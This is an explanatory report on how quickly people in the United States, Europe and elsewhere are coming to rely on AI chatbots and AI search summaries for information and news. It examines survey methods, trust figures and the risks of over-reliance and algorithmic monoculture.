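# How fast people are coming to rely on AI for information, news and advice

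## What it means to rely on AI for information

Relying on artificial intelligence (AI) for information means letting its answers shape what one believes or decides. People get these answers mainly from chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which reply to questions in conversation, and from AI search summaries, the AI-written answers that Google and other search engines place above their links. Both use large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate text. ChatGPT was released in November 2022. By mid-2026 it had close to a billion weekly active users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of U.S. adults used chatbots and 60% read AI search summaries, based on a February survey by Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization.

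The speed of this change matters because schools, election offices and other institutions adapt slowly, and may still be working from old assumptions after much of the public has come to rely on AI. Habits are also easier to shape while people are still forming them.

### A ladder of dependence

Figures like these count the people who use AI but don't show how much they depend on it. Dependence can be divided into seven increasing levels: exposure, occasional use, habitual use, use for a particular purpose, use of AI as the main source, acting on answers without checking them, and loss of the alternatives.

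Exposure means seeing AI-written information, whether or not one asked for it. Much of it goes unnoticed. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detection program over 10,000 English-language webpages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of them. Among pages that appeared after ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third. The program also flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, which gives a rough idea of its false positive rate. The study counted pages rather than readers, so an unread page counts as much as a popular one.

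Use begins when a person deliberately asks an AI system for something. In the February survey, 24% of US adults used a chatbot daily, 10% several times a week and 15% less often. Occasional use can turn into a habit fairly quickly. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The sample covered accounts opened from mid-October 2025 and activity up to the end of May 2026, so the six-month figures cover only people who joined in autumn 2025.

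What people use AI for should be considered separately, because a wrong answer about a medicine does more harm than a wrong answer about a film. In the same Pew survey, 20% of adults said they used chatbots for medical advice and 13% for news. Those answers do not show whether AI had become anyone's main source, meaning the one they turn to first or believe when sources conflict. Someone who reads two newspapers and asks a chatbot about an occasional headline would also answer yes to the news question.

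At high levels of reliance, a person acts on AI answers without checking them. At the highest level, she could not easily check them even if she wanted to, because other sources have disappeared or she has lost the skill of using them. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single lapses of judgment from this longer pattern, in which AI replaces a person's own learning and judgment. The paper compares the pattern with reliance on pocket calculators. Losing speed at mental arithmetic does little damage, because calculators are very reliable and the skill is narrow. Language models are less reliable, and people could lose skills they need everywhere else, such as weighing evidence.

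People don't always use AI regularly before they start trusting its answers. A first-time user may take a dose of medicine within a minute of reading a chatbot's answer, while a daily user may check everything. A rise in daily use is therefore weak evidence that more people are acting on AI answers without checking them.

### One week, three ways of measuring it

Ana, a hypothetical American voter, uses AI three times in the week before a referendum. On Monday she searches Google on her laptop with a question about freezing cooked rice and reads the AI summary. On Wednesday she describes a rash to the ChatGPT app on her phone. On Friday she opens the ChatGPT website on her laptop, without signing in, and asks what a ballot measure would change.

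A survey would count Ana's search on Monday only if she had noticed that she was reading an AI summary. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people whether they ever read AI summaries at the top of search results, 10% were not sure. OpenAI's records would not include her search, since the summary came from Google. A web-traffic panel, a group of people who let researchers log the addresses they visit, would contain the search but not necessarily the summary. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) took the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults and reran their Google searches in April to see whether a summary appeared. By that method, 58% of the panel had been shown at least one summary, but it is unknown whether they read it.

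A survey would capture Ana's question on Wednesday well, provided she remembers it and is willing to report it. OpenAI's records would hold the message itself. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts messages into "asking" (seeking information), "doing" (getting ChatGPT to produce something) and "expressing" (sharing a view or feeling), and Ana's would count as asking. Those data cover only individual plans, so they would omit the same question sent from an employer's account. The browsing panel would miss Ana's question altogether because, according to Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, it covered only web browsers on registered devices, not other applications.

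Ana's ballot question on Friday is the hardest of her uses to find in the data. Gottfried and colleagues reported on nine purposes for using chatbots, from work tasks to companionship, but voting was not among them. Ana would presumably say that she uses chatbots to search for information, as 42% of adults did, and her ballot question would not be counted separately. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) automatically classified a large sample of real conversations, but it left out logged-out users and anyone under 18, as United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* notes. The traffic panel in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) counts ChatGPT sessions whether or not the person has signed in. Ana would add one session to her household's count, or two if she reopened the conversation more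 than an hour later.

The table sets out what each method could show for every rung.

| Rung | Survey | Chatbot company's records | Web-traffic panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Only what people notice and remember | No; a search summary sits in the search company's logs | Yes, for searches in a tracked browser |
| Occasional use | Yes | Yes, for the accounts it counts | In browsers, not in apps |
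| Habitual use | Yes, with a question on frequency | Yes, from message counts | In part, since app use is missing |
| Particular purpose | Only purposes on the questionnaire | Yes, by automatic label | Seldom; an address may not reveal the question |
| Main source | Only with a question that compares sources | No; other sources are out of view | In part, from visits to other sites |
| Acting without checking | Only by people's own account | No; the action happens elsewhere | In part, from missing clicks on sources |
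| Loss of alternatives | In part, from repeated questions over years | No | In part, from falling visits to other sites |

Some figures for chatbot use seem to conflict because they measure different things. In August 2024, a third of US adults told Pew they had ever used a chatbot. In March 2025, only 13% of the browsing panel visited the website of a chatbot or similar AI tool. The first figure covers use at any time on any device, while the second covers a single month in tracked browsers.

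### Why use is not over-reliance

Relying on an accurate source is sensible. People rely on railway timetables and pharmacists every day without testing them. Over-reliance means accepting AI answers more often than their accuracy warrants, especially when they are wrong. Under-reliance, the opposite failure, means rejecting correct answers. Ibrahim and colleagues treat over-reliance as a behavior, distinct from trust, which is an attitude. Someone in a hurry, for example, may copy an answer she does not much trust.

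It is hard to tell whether a person has relied on an answer. If Ana already thought her rash was eczema and ChatGPT agreed, the answer may have changed nothing. Researchers therefore often record a person's view before and after the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues describe one measure, the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer for the AI's. Another measure, the weight of advice, is used for numerical estimates. It is the distance a person moved from her first estimate, divided by the distance between that estimate and the AI's. Someone who guesses 100, receives an AI estimate of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Neither measure shows whether the person was wise to change her answer.

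To judge whether people rely on AI appropriately, one needs to know how accurate its answers were. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counts reliance as appropriate only if people can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. By that standard, a person who accepts everything from a highly accurate system is merely complying with it, even though she does well. The standard may be too strict for everyday life. Suppose a chatbot answers 95 of 100 health questions correctly, and the websites Ana would otherwise have found answer 85 correctly. If she accepts every answer, she ends up with five false beliefs instead of 15. But whether accepting every answer is a good policy depends a great deal on which five were wrong.

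Checking can catch some of those five. In Pew's browsing data, people clicked a source inside the AI summary on just 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* reports Google's objection that the method was flawed and the searches unrepresentative. Even if the 1% figure is accurate, it doesn't measure over-reliance, because many of the summaries were presumably right, and some readers may have checked elsewhere or not cared much about the answer. People who do click a source still have to work out whether it supports the particular claim, and *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that a citation is not enough unless they can.

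Better systems would make fewer errors, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the remaining errors would be more convincing and harder to spot. If people check less as accuracy rises, they may catch a smaller share of the errors, and researchers would need to measure whether this outweighs the benefit of having fewer of them.

### Epistemic risk and concentrated influence

The harm from relying on AI for information depends on how accurate its answers are, whether people check them, and how many people end up with the same error. An error can become a public problem if enough people have it.

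Epistemic risk is the risk that people or societies become worse at forming true beliefs and correcting false ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term "epistemic erosion" for a slow version of this, in which the combined effect of many AI products, rather than any single one, weakens a society's ability to tell fact from fiction. For example, the residents of a town might ask a chatbot about the council instead of reading the local newspaper. The answers would be good at first, because they draw on the newspaper's reporting, and a test of the chatbot's accuracy would find no problem. But if the newspaper lost its readers and closed, nobody would report from council meetings, the answers would get worse, and residents would have nothing to compare them with.

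Concentrated influence means that a few AI systems, or the companies behind them, shape the beliefs of very many people. Suppose most voters in Ana's state ask the same chatbot about the ballot measure, and it tells them, wrongly, that the measure would end free school meals. The mistake reaches all of them in the same week and sways them in the same direction. Even without an error, a company would influence just as many people by deciding which arguments its chatbot puts first.

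When people all rely on one source, its errors reach everyone at once, even if average accuracy is unchanged. Suppose a million people ask the same question, and every source has a 5% chance of getting it wrong. If they are spread evenly over a thousand sources whose errors are unrelated, about 50,000 will usually be misinformed, and most of their neighbors will have the right answer and can correct them. If all million ask one system, the expected number is still 50,000, but there is a 95% chance that nobody is misinformed and a 5% chance that everybody is.

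Two computer scientists, Kleinberg and Raghavan, formalized this concern in 2021 under the name "algorithmic monoculture." They showed, according to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), that a shared rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) explains that when many institutions use one model, their errors become correlated and the benefit of having many judges disappears.

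Using several companies' AI products helps only if they make different mistakes. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns that systems with overlapping training data and similar goals may converge. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found such convergence in one narrow field, where four families of language model leaned in nearly the same wrong directions across 12,000 answers about 300 writing systems. How worrying this is depends on how much agreement we would expect anyway. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that there is no neutral baseline for expected agreement, partly because some questions are hard and many models will miss them.

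### Reading the numbers

Most figures on AI use come from surveys, whose accuracy depends partly on how participants are recruited. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center, for example, draws home addresses at random and invites one adult from each household. An opt-in panel consists of people who volunteered to take surveys, often for a reward. Pew's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) tested three samples of each kind against 28 benchmarks, mostly from government data. The probability-based samples were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points, and the opt-in samples by 5.8.

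Opt-in polls can be badly wrong about young adults, who are also among the heaviest users of AI. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* describes an opt-in poll from December 2023 that found striking levels of Holocaust denial among Americans under 30. When Pew studied the question with a probability-based sample, it found very few deniers.

Random selection does not guarantee a perfect sample either. In the February 2026 survey, 12% of the people Pew approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those it then invited joined the panel, 40% of the joiners were still active, and 87% of the active members it sampled took part. Multiplied together, these rates come to about 3%. Pew weights the answers to match the population on age, education, internet use and other traits. The published margin of error, 1.6 points either way, accounts for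 chance in the sampling but not for every way those 3% might differ from everyone else. Pew's 2023 comparison found one such difference when all three probability-based panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points. Surveys about AI and voting may also over-represent politically engaged people.

The share of US adults who told Pew they used ChatGPT rose from 34% in early 2025 to 44% in February 2026. That is a rise of 10 percentage points, the difference between the two percentages, or 29%, because 10 is 29% of 34. A headline may use either figure. Pew also changed the question from whether people had ever used ChatGPT to whether they ever use it. Someone who tried it once in 2023 and gave up could truthfully answer yes to the first and no to the second. A percentage also depends on its denominator, the group it is a share of. In the February survey, 42% of chatbot users,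 or 20% of all adults, used chatbots for medical advice.

Companies usually report weekly active users, the accounts that used a service at least once in seven days. OpenAI counts a user as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month, and its published trends exclude people under 18. According to *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, OpenAI has acknowledged that it may count some people twice because they have several accounts or use several devices without signing in. The measure also counts someone who asks one question a week the same as someone who asks 50 a day, so it can understate how fast dependence is growing. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the number of ChatGPT messages grew faster than the number of weekly users, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*.

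## Surveys of general AI use across countries and age groups

Surveys can reach people who never use a chatbot and so don't appear in AI companies' records. They are also the best evidence on how use varies with age, education and income. But answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Two polls of the same country, taken a few months apart, can differ by more than 10 percentage points even if nobody's habits have changed.

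### American adults in February 2026

Pew's February survey of 5,119 US adults found that 49% used a chatbot, up from 33% in August 2024 (Gottfried et al.). About half of users did so daily. Of all adults, 4% used chatbots "almost constantly," 12% several times a day and 8% about once a day.

The most common use was searching for information, which 86% of users and 42% of all adults did. Among employed adults, 38% used chatbots for work. A quarter of all adults used them for fun, 10% for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Most users (58%) thought chatbots helped keep them informed, and 10% thought the opposite. These answers may be unreliable, because people misled by a chatbot usually don't know it.

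Chatbot use differed most by age. Among adults under 30, 66% used chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and older. Upper-income adults were more likely to use them than lower-income adults (66% and 41%). Use was also higher among Asian adults (70%) than among White, Black and Hispanic adults (46% to 49%), and this difference remained after Pew accounted for age, gender, income and education. Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to use chatbots.

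Overall use was similar among men (50%) and women (47%), whereas men had led by 11 points in 2024. Men were still more likely than women to use chatbots daily (27% compared with 20%).

Adults under 30 used AI the most, but about half of them expected it to harm society over the next 20 years, a larger share than in any older group.

Pew asked people who don't use chatbots about five possible reasons why. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, 54% said the same of worries about their personal information, and 45% of doubts about chatbots' accuracy. Not knowing how to use one was a major reason for 29%, and fear of other people's judgment for only 3%.

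Only 5% of non-users thought it extremely or very likely that they would use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and another 16% thought it somewhat likely. If everyone in both groups started and no current users stopped, use would rise by about 10 points, to around 60% of adults. That would roughly match the recent pace. Two-thirds of adults were non-users in August 2024, and on balance about a quarter of them had started 18 months later. Stated intentions are an unreliable guide, though, because people may come across a chatbot in a phone or a work program without looking for one.

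### What the new question does to the trend

The rise from 33% to 49% compares answers to two different questions. In 2026, Pew changed the wording of its general chatbot question from "ever used" to "ever use," as it did with its ChatGPT question. It also asked everyone, whereas in 2024 it had asked only people who had heard of chatbots.

The new wording should lower the figure because it leaves out people who had tried a chatbot and given up. That alone would mean the real growth was larger than 16 points, though there were probably few such people. *How are Americans using AI?*, a June 2025 survey of 1,163 adults by the think tank Brookings, found that 4% were using AI less than they had a year earlier, while about 40% were using it more. That comparison would miss anyone who gave up before mid-2024.

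Asking everyone could push the figure the other way. In August 2024, Pew counted the 28% of adults who had heard nothing about chatbots as non-users without asking them, though a few may have used one without knowing the word. By February 2026 only 13% had heard nothing, so this effect is presumably small too. Neither change could plausibly explain most of a 16-point rise, but the size of the rise is uncertain by at least a few points.

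Throughout the period, Pew has also asked Americans how often they think they "interact with" AI. The share who said at least once a day fell from 41% in December 2022 to 34% in February 2024, then rose to 40% in August 2024 and 51% in February 2026. People's idea of what counts as AI probably changed during the fall, since Americans are unlikely to have had less contact with AI after a year of ChatGPT than in the weeks after its release. Pew's earlier surveys also opened by defining AI as technology that learns human tasks such as recognizing speech or pictures, but the 2026 survey did not.

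### Why polls of one country disagree

NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed about 1,100 to 1,250 US adults in April, August and November 2025, asking each time, "How often do you use AI for personal activities in your everyday life?" According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share answering daily rose from 15% in April to 21% in November, and the share answering never fell from 51% to 38%.

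By November, 62% of adults used AI in their personal lives at least occasionally. Three months later, Pew found that 49% used chatbots for any purpose. The difference doesn't show that AI use fell, because the second figure covers only chatbots.

The breakdown by frequency suggests a better explanation. The two surveys found similar shares of daily users, 21% in NORC's and 24% in Pew's, but they differ on less frequent use. In NORC's survey, 42% of adults used AI weekly or occasionally, while in Pew's, 25% used a chatbot less than daily. Someone who occasionally reads an AI summary above her search results could reasonably say that she uses AI but not a chatbot, and 60% of adults in Pew's survey read those summaries. Whether a survey asks about "AI" or "chatbots" therefore matters most for light users and hardly at all for daily chatbot users.

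Pew asked the same people about AI and chatbots in the same week. While 51% said they interacted with AI at least once a day, only 24% said they used a chatbot that often.

Surveys that define AI more broadly find even higher use. Brookings cites a late-2024 study by Telescope and the polling company Gallup, which found that about 99% of Americans used at least one product with AI features every week, such as a navigation app or voice assistant. Only 36% of respondents realized that such products used AI, so answers to survey questions about AI use depend partly on whether people recognize it.

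Estimates of AI use at work can depend heavily on who is counted. In June 2025, Brookings found that 21% of adults used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) in their professional role. In NORC's August survey, 51% used AI at their workplace at least occasionally. Both surveys drew on AmeriSpeak, a panel NORC recruits mostly from a random sample of addresses. Brookings' 21% is a share of all adults, including retired people. Among people who were working, the share was between 27% and 29%. The remaining gap is more than 20 points, and two months of growth can't explain much of it. The rest probably comes from the difference between "generative AI" and "AI," and perhaps between a professional role and a workplace.

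Leaving out older people also raises a survey's figure for AI use. Brookings cites the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, who found that 39.6% of people aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in late 2024. People aged 65 and over make up a little under a quarter of US adults, so if Pew had left them out in February 2026, its figure of 49% would have been about 57%.

| Survey | Date | What it measured | Share |
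|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Telescope | Late 2024 | Used a product with AI features in a week | 99% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Late 2024 | Used generative AI, ages 18 to 64 | 40% |
| Brookings | June 2025 | Used generative AI for at least one personal purpose | 57% |
| NORC | November 2025 | Used AI for personal activities, at least occasionally | 62% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | Interacted with AI at least once a day | 51% |
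| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | Used a chatbot, at any frequency | 49% |

With about 1,100 respondents, chance alone can move a result by at least 3 points either way. NORC's rise in daily use from 19% in August to 21% in November is well within that range, but the 13-point fall in never-users since April is far too large to be chance. Results for subgroups are even less certain. NORC describes a decline among people aged 30 to 44, from 70% in August to 65% in November, but perhaps a quarter of the sample is in that age group, so a 5-point change could easily be chance.

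NORC's November survey also asked about trust, which is closer to reliance than use is. It found that 5% of adults had a lot of trust in information from AI and 45% had some. Among daily users, 80% had at least some trust, compared with 20% of people who never used AI. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence. It is equally possible that people who already trusted AI were more likely to start using it, and a single survey can't show which explanation is right.

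### Official surveys in Europe

European governments measure AI use with much larger samples. In 2025, national statistics offices across the European Union (EU) asked about AI use for the first time, surveying about 330,000 people aged 16 to 74. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 33% had used generative AI tools in the previous three months. This is lower than the American figures, but the question was stricter because it covered only those three months and, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026), asked whether people had used the tools "to create content like text, images, programming code, or videos."

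That phrase may cause the survey to miss some people who use AI to get information. Someone who asks ChatGPT whether he can take two medicines together receives text, but he may not think of himself as creating content. Nobody seems to have tested how many people answer no for this reason, so it is unclear how far Europe trailed the United States in 2025.

Four countries' results for 2026 show that the 2025 figure quickly became outdated. The Norwegian results come from NRK's *Sju av ti nordmenn bruker kunstig intelligens* (2026). The other three come from national statistics offices: Tilastokeskus in Finland (*Tekoälyn käyttö yleistynyt nopeasti*, 2026), Centrālā statistikas pārvalde in Latvia (*Mākslīgo intelektu izmanto jau vairāk nekā puse interneta lietotāju Latvijā*, 2026) and INE in Spain (*Encuesta sobre Equipamiento y Uso de Tecnologías de la Información y Comunicación*, 2026).

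| Country | Whom the percentage covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | People aged 16 to 79 | 54% | 69% |
| Finland | People aged 16 to 89 | 41% | 58% |
| Latvia | Internet users | 35% | 58% |
| Spain | People aged 16 to 74 | 38% | 55% |

AI use rose by at least 15 percentage points in a year in each country. The countries aren't a random sample, so their results aren't enough to calculate the EU average for 2026, but it is very likely well above 33%.

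AI use is probably higher in Finland than in Latvia, although the table shows 58% for both. The Finnish figure includes people aged 75 to 89, few of whom use AI. For 2025, Eurostat reported 46% for Finland, counting people only up to 74, while Tilastokeskus reported 41% for people up to 89. On Eurostat's definition, Finland's 2026 figure would presumably be several points above 58%. Latvia's would be about 55%, because its 58% covers only internet users and 94.3% of Latvians regularly go online.

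These surveys would count someone who used AI once in three months as a user. Fewer people use it regularly, as the European Central Bank's survey of about 20,000 people in 11 euro-area countries shows. The share of workers using AI doubled from 26% in 2024 to 52% in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *AI makes its way into the office* (2026). The bank's figure for weekly use in November was 44%, and only about 18% used AI daily, according to Business Quarter's *Euro area workplace AI adoption reaches 44%* (2026).

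More people in the EU used AI for personal purposes than for work in 2025. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* reports that 25.1% of all people aged 16 to 74 used it for personal purposes, 15.1% for work and 9.4% for formal education. Eurostat's own article puts use for work above 50% in each of the main working-age groups, which is consistent with the 15.1% only if Eurostat's figures are shares of AI users.

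Only 7% of European non-users gave privacy and security as their reason, while 54% of American non-users called privacy a major reason. Most of this difference may come from how the surveys asked the question. Eurostat reports each person's main reason, which for 64% was that they felt no need. Pew let people rate every reason separately, so a person with no interest in chatbots could also object to them on privacy grounds. In both surveys, lack of interest or need was the most common reason, and not knowing how was well behind.

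Figures from Latvia's statistics office, Centrālā statistikas pārvalde, imply that about two-thirds of the country's internet users who don't use AI cite lack of need, in line with the rest of the EU. The office reports 27.4%, but this must be a share of all internet users, because the reasons it lists add up to about 40%, close to the 41.8% of Latvian internet users who don't use AI.

### Age, sex and education

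In each of these countries, young people are the most likely to use AI. In 2026, 83% of people aged 16 to 24 used it in Spain, 85% in Finland and about 90% in Norway, as did 91% of internet users that age in Latvia. The share of people in these groups who use AI at all has little room left to grow.

AI use among older people is now growing quickly from a very low base. Teknisk Ukeblad's *SSB* reports that use in Norway grew fastest among people aged 75 to 79, rising by 23 percentage points in a year. In Finland, just over 10% of people aged 75 to 89 had used generative AI in 2026, up from 4%.

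Whether the age gap in AI use is closing depends on how it is measured. From 2025 to 2026, use among Latvian internet users rose from 5.7% to 18.4% for those aged 65 to 74, and from 72.7% to 91.3% for those aged 16 to 24. The younger group went from being almost 13 times as likely to use AI to about 5 times as likely, but the difference between the groups grew from 67 to 73 percentage points. The percentage-point gap is more useful for judging how many people might absorb the same error, because it reflects the number of people involved.

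The gap between men and women is small and shrinking in most places. Across the EU in 2025, 35% of men and 30% of women used AI. In Spain the gap narrowed from 4 percentage points to about 1 in a year. In Portugal women have moved ahead, with 53.2% using AI compared with 48.8% of men (Rodrigues, 2026, *Mais de metade da população entre os 16 e os 74 anos*). Men still lead in Finland, where 62% of them use AI compared with slightly more than half of women, but the gap nearly disappears among university graduates.

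NORC found a wider gap in the United States than Pew did, with 67% of men and 58% of women reporting AI use in November 2025. Question wording may also contribute to the gap between men and women. Pew found that men were more likely than women to have heard a lot about AI, and people who know more about AI may recognize more of what they do as using it.

AI use varies more by education than by sex. In the EU in 2025, 49% of people with a high level of education used generative AI, compared with 26% at the medium level and 22% at the lowest. Euronews (2026) notes that Ireland was an exception, where people with little education used it most. The United States has a similar gap, which widened in 2025. Between April and November, personal use rose from 59% to 78% among Americans with a bachelor's degree and from 39% to 50% among those with no more than a high school education, according to NORC.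 Use in the second group did not rise after August. The relative gap is larger for frequent use. In June 2025, Brookings found that 20% of graduates used AI at least daily, compared with 8% of people whose education ended with high school.

Some of the gap in AI use between more and less educated people reflects age, since older people tend to have had less schooling, and some reflects the kind of work graduates do. Because the most educated people use AI more, they benefit more if its answers are mostly helpful and are more exposed if the answers are often misleading, though they may also be better at noticing errors.

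The Latvian survey offers a little evidence on that last point. In 2026, 26.9% of internet users said they had checked whether something they saw online was true. The share was 35.9% among graduates, 40.6% among people aged 16 to 24, and 10.5% among those aged 65 to 74. So the groups that used AI most also checked most. However, the question covered everything online, and someone who checks a suspicious video may still accept what a chatbot tells them.

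### Richer and poorer people and countries

People with higher incomes usually use AI more. According to Euronews, people in the highest-income households were the main users in 22 EU countries, but in Belgium and Slovakia the main users were people in the lowest-income households. Students may account for part of these exceptions, since they were the top users in all 25 EU countries compared and many have little money.

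Wealth explains less of the difference between countries. The lowest rates of generative AI use in the EU in 2025 were in Romania (18%), Italy (20%) and Bulgaria (23%), and the highest were in Denmark (48%), Estonia and Malta (47% each). Romania and Bulgaria are among the EU's poorest members and Denmark is among its richest. But Italy is richer per person than Estonia, and Estonians were more than twice as likely to use generative AI. Italy's population is older, which would lower its rate. Language, schooling and familiarity with online services could also matter, but a single year of data can't show how much each contributes.

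These patterns are not a reliable guide to the rest of the world. The United States and the EU together hold roughly a tenth of the world's population. Countries such as India and Nigeria have much younger populations than Europe, which would tend to raise AI use, but a smaller share of their people are online, which would lower it. Online surveys can hide the second effect. Suppose half the people in a country are online and 60% of respondents to an online poll use AI. The share of the whole population is then closer to 30%, and the people missing from the poll are likely to be poorer, older and more rural than those in it.

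### Children and others the surveys miss

The standard surveys leave out most children. Pew's and NORC's begin at 18 and Eurostat's at 16, although school is where many people form the habit of asking AI. The available evidence suggests very high use. Comunidade Cultura e Arte's *Cerca de 85% das crianças e jovens portugueses* (2026) reports that about 85% of Portuguese children aged 9 to 17 had used generative AI tools at least once, though not necessarily regularly. In Latvia, 95.8% of pupils and students who were online used AI, 81.0% for private purposes and 72.3% for their education. Gottfried and colleagues note that searching for information is a top use of chatbots among American teenagers, as it is among adults.

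Adults who have switched to chatbots once had other ways of finding things out and could perhaps return to them, unlike children who have always asked a chatbot. Asking only whether someone uses AI doesn't distinguish between these groups. The European survey questions on AI began in 2025, too late to record how today's teenagers looked things up before they used AI.

Eurostat's figures stop at age 74. Data from Finland suggest that use above that age is still low, though it more than doubled there in a year. Pew surveys only people living outside institutions, so its results exclude nursing home residents and prisoners. It interviews in English and Spanish, and its estimates for Asian adults represent English speakers only. The finding that 70% of Asian Americans use chatbots may therefore not hold for recent immigrants who speak little English, some of whom might have particular reason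 to rely on a chatbot for translation or help with official forms.

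## Surveys of AI as a source of news

Far fewer people get news from AI chatbots than use chatbots at all. In surveys from 2026, between 10% and 19% of people said they got news from chatbots, depending on the country and the question, and only about 1% called a chatbot their main or preferred source. The share who get news this way is rising quickly, though, and many of them are unsure whether the news is true.

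### The Digital News Report 2026

The largest survey on the subject is the annual Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at the University of Oxford. For the 2026 edition, the institute surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, most of them countries. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the report, reports that 10% of respondents used chatbots for news weekly, up from 7% in 2025. Only 1% said AI was their main source of news, so about nine in ten weekly users mainly got their news elsewhere.

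Use of AI for other purposes is much more common. The institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, which covered six markets, found that weekly use of generative AI for any purpose rose from 18% to 34% in a year.

The 10% is not an estimate for the world's population. The survey reached about 2,000 people per market, so a small country counts roughly as much as a large one. The survey was also conducted online, which matters most in poorer countries, where many people are offline.

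Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe. People in these places are more likely to get news through social media and other platforms than directly from a publisher. Use presumably grew little, if at all, in Northern and Western Europe and North America, which the institute does not list among the sources of growth.

Young people are the most likely to use chatbots for news, as they are for everything else. The share was 17% among people aged 18 to 24, up from 15% in 2025, and 5% in the oldest group. It grew fastest among people aged 25 to 34, rising 4 percentage points.

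People who follow the news closely are also the most likely to use chatbots for it. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% used them for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Use was also above average on the far left (16%) and far right (15%). The institute attributes this partly to these groups' greater interest in news. For now, many people who ask chatbots about the news have other sources to compare the answers with. That could change if more people who read little other news start using chatbots.

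### What people use chatbots for

In 45 markets, the institute asked people who use chatbots for news how they use them. The most common use was asking follow-up questions (42%). People also used chatbots to get the latest news (35%), summarize stories (34%), ask whether a news source was reliable (33%) and make news easier to understand (30%).

These uses imply different kinds of reliance. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a term in an article they have read has seen the original reporting, while someone who asks for the latest news depends on the chatbot to choose the stories as well as describe them. Asking whether a source is reliable may give the chatbot the most influence, because the answer can affect what the person reads and believes afterward. This use ranked high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. A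 chatbot might well help people there recognize propaganda, but they would have few trusted sources to check its answers against.

The most common use of AI for news varied by market. In Taiwan and South Korea, where many people get news from aggregators, it was getting the news. In Canada and the UK it was summarizing news, and in Austria it was making news easier to understand.

Among people who used chatbots for news, 42% said they wanted more depth or explanation, and 39% said chatbots were faster than other ways of getting news. About a third used them to translate news into their preferred language. For 24%, a chatbot was the first place they went for most things. This group was only about 2% of everyone surveyed, but they may be getting news from chatbots more out of habit than because they judged chatbots good at it.

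### Trust and use

Only 20% of people trusted news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. The share trusting chatbot news was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among non-users. "Users" here must mean people who use chatbots for news rather than for any purpose, because an overall figure of 20% requires users to be about 11% of the sample, which is close to the 10% who use chatbots for news.

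Use of chatbots for news also tends to be higher in markets where more people trust them, and this correlation is stronger than it is for social media. The Reuters Institute suggests that this is because people come across news on social media by accident but have to choose to ask a chatbot for it, which they are more likely to do if they trust it.

That is plausible, but as with NORC's finding on trust among daily users, a single survey can't show whether trust leads to use or the reverse. People who tried a chatbot, disliked the answers and stopped would count as non-users, which would raise average trust among the remaining users. Enthusiasm for new technology could also lead people to both use and trust chatbots.

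The pattern across markets doesn't show whether trust leads people to use chatbots either, because part of it follows automatically from the difference between users and non-users. Suppose that 44% of users and 17% of non-users trust chatbots in every market. Average trust would be about 18% in a market where 5% of people use chatbots for news, and about 22% in one where 20% do. Researchers could interview the same people repeatedly to see whether trust rises before or after they start using chatbots.

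Predictions of how much people will rely on chatbots for news depend on whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. If trust comes first, widespread distrust will hold back use. If use comes first, distrust among non-users will do little to protect them from relying on chatbots, because it will fade once they start using them.

### The 4% who click through

In 27 markets, the institute asked how often people click through from a chatbot to the original news source. 4% said always or often, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. These are percentages of everyone surveyed, including people who never use chatbots for news, so they don't show how often chatbot users click through.

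In those 27 markets, 9% of people used chatbots for news, and 4% said they always or often clicked through. That is about 44% of those who used chatbots for news, though the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 53% because the institute rounded both figures.

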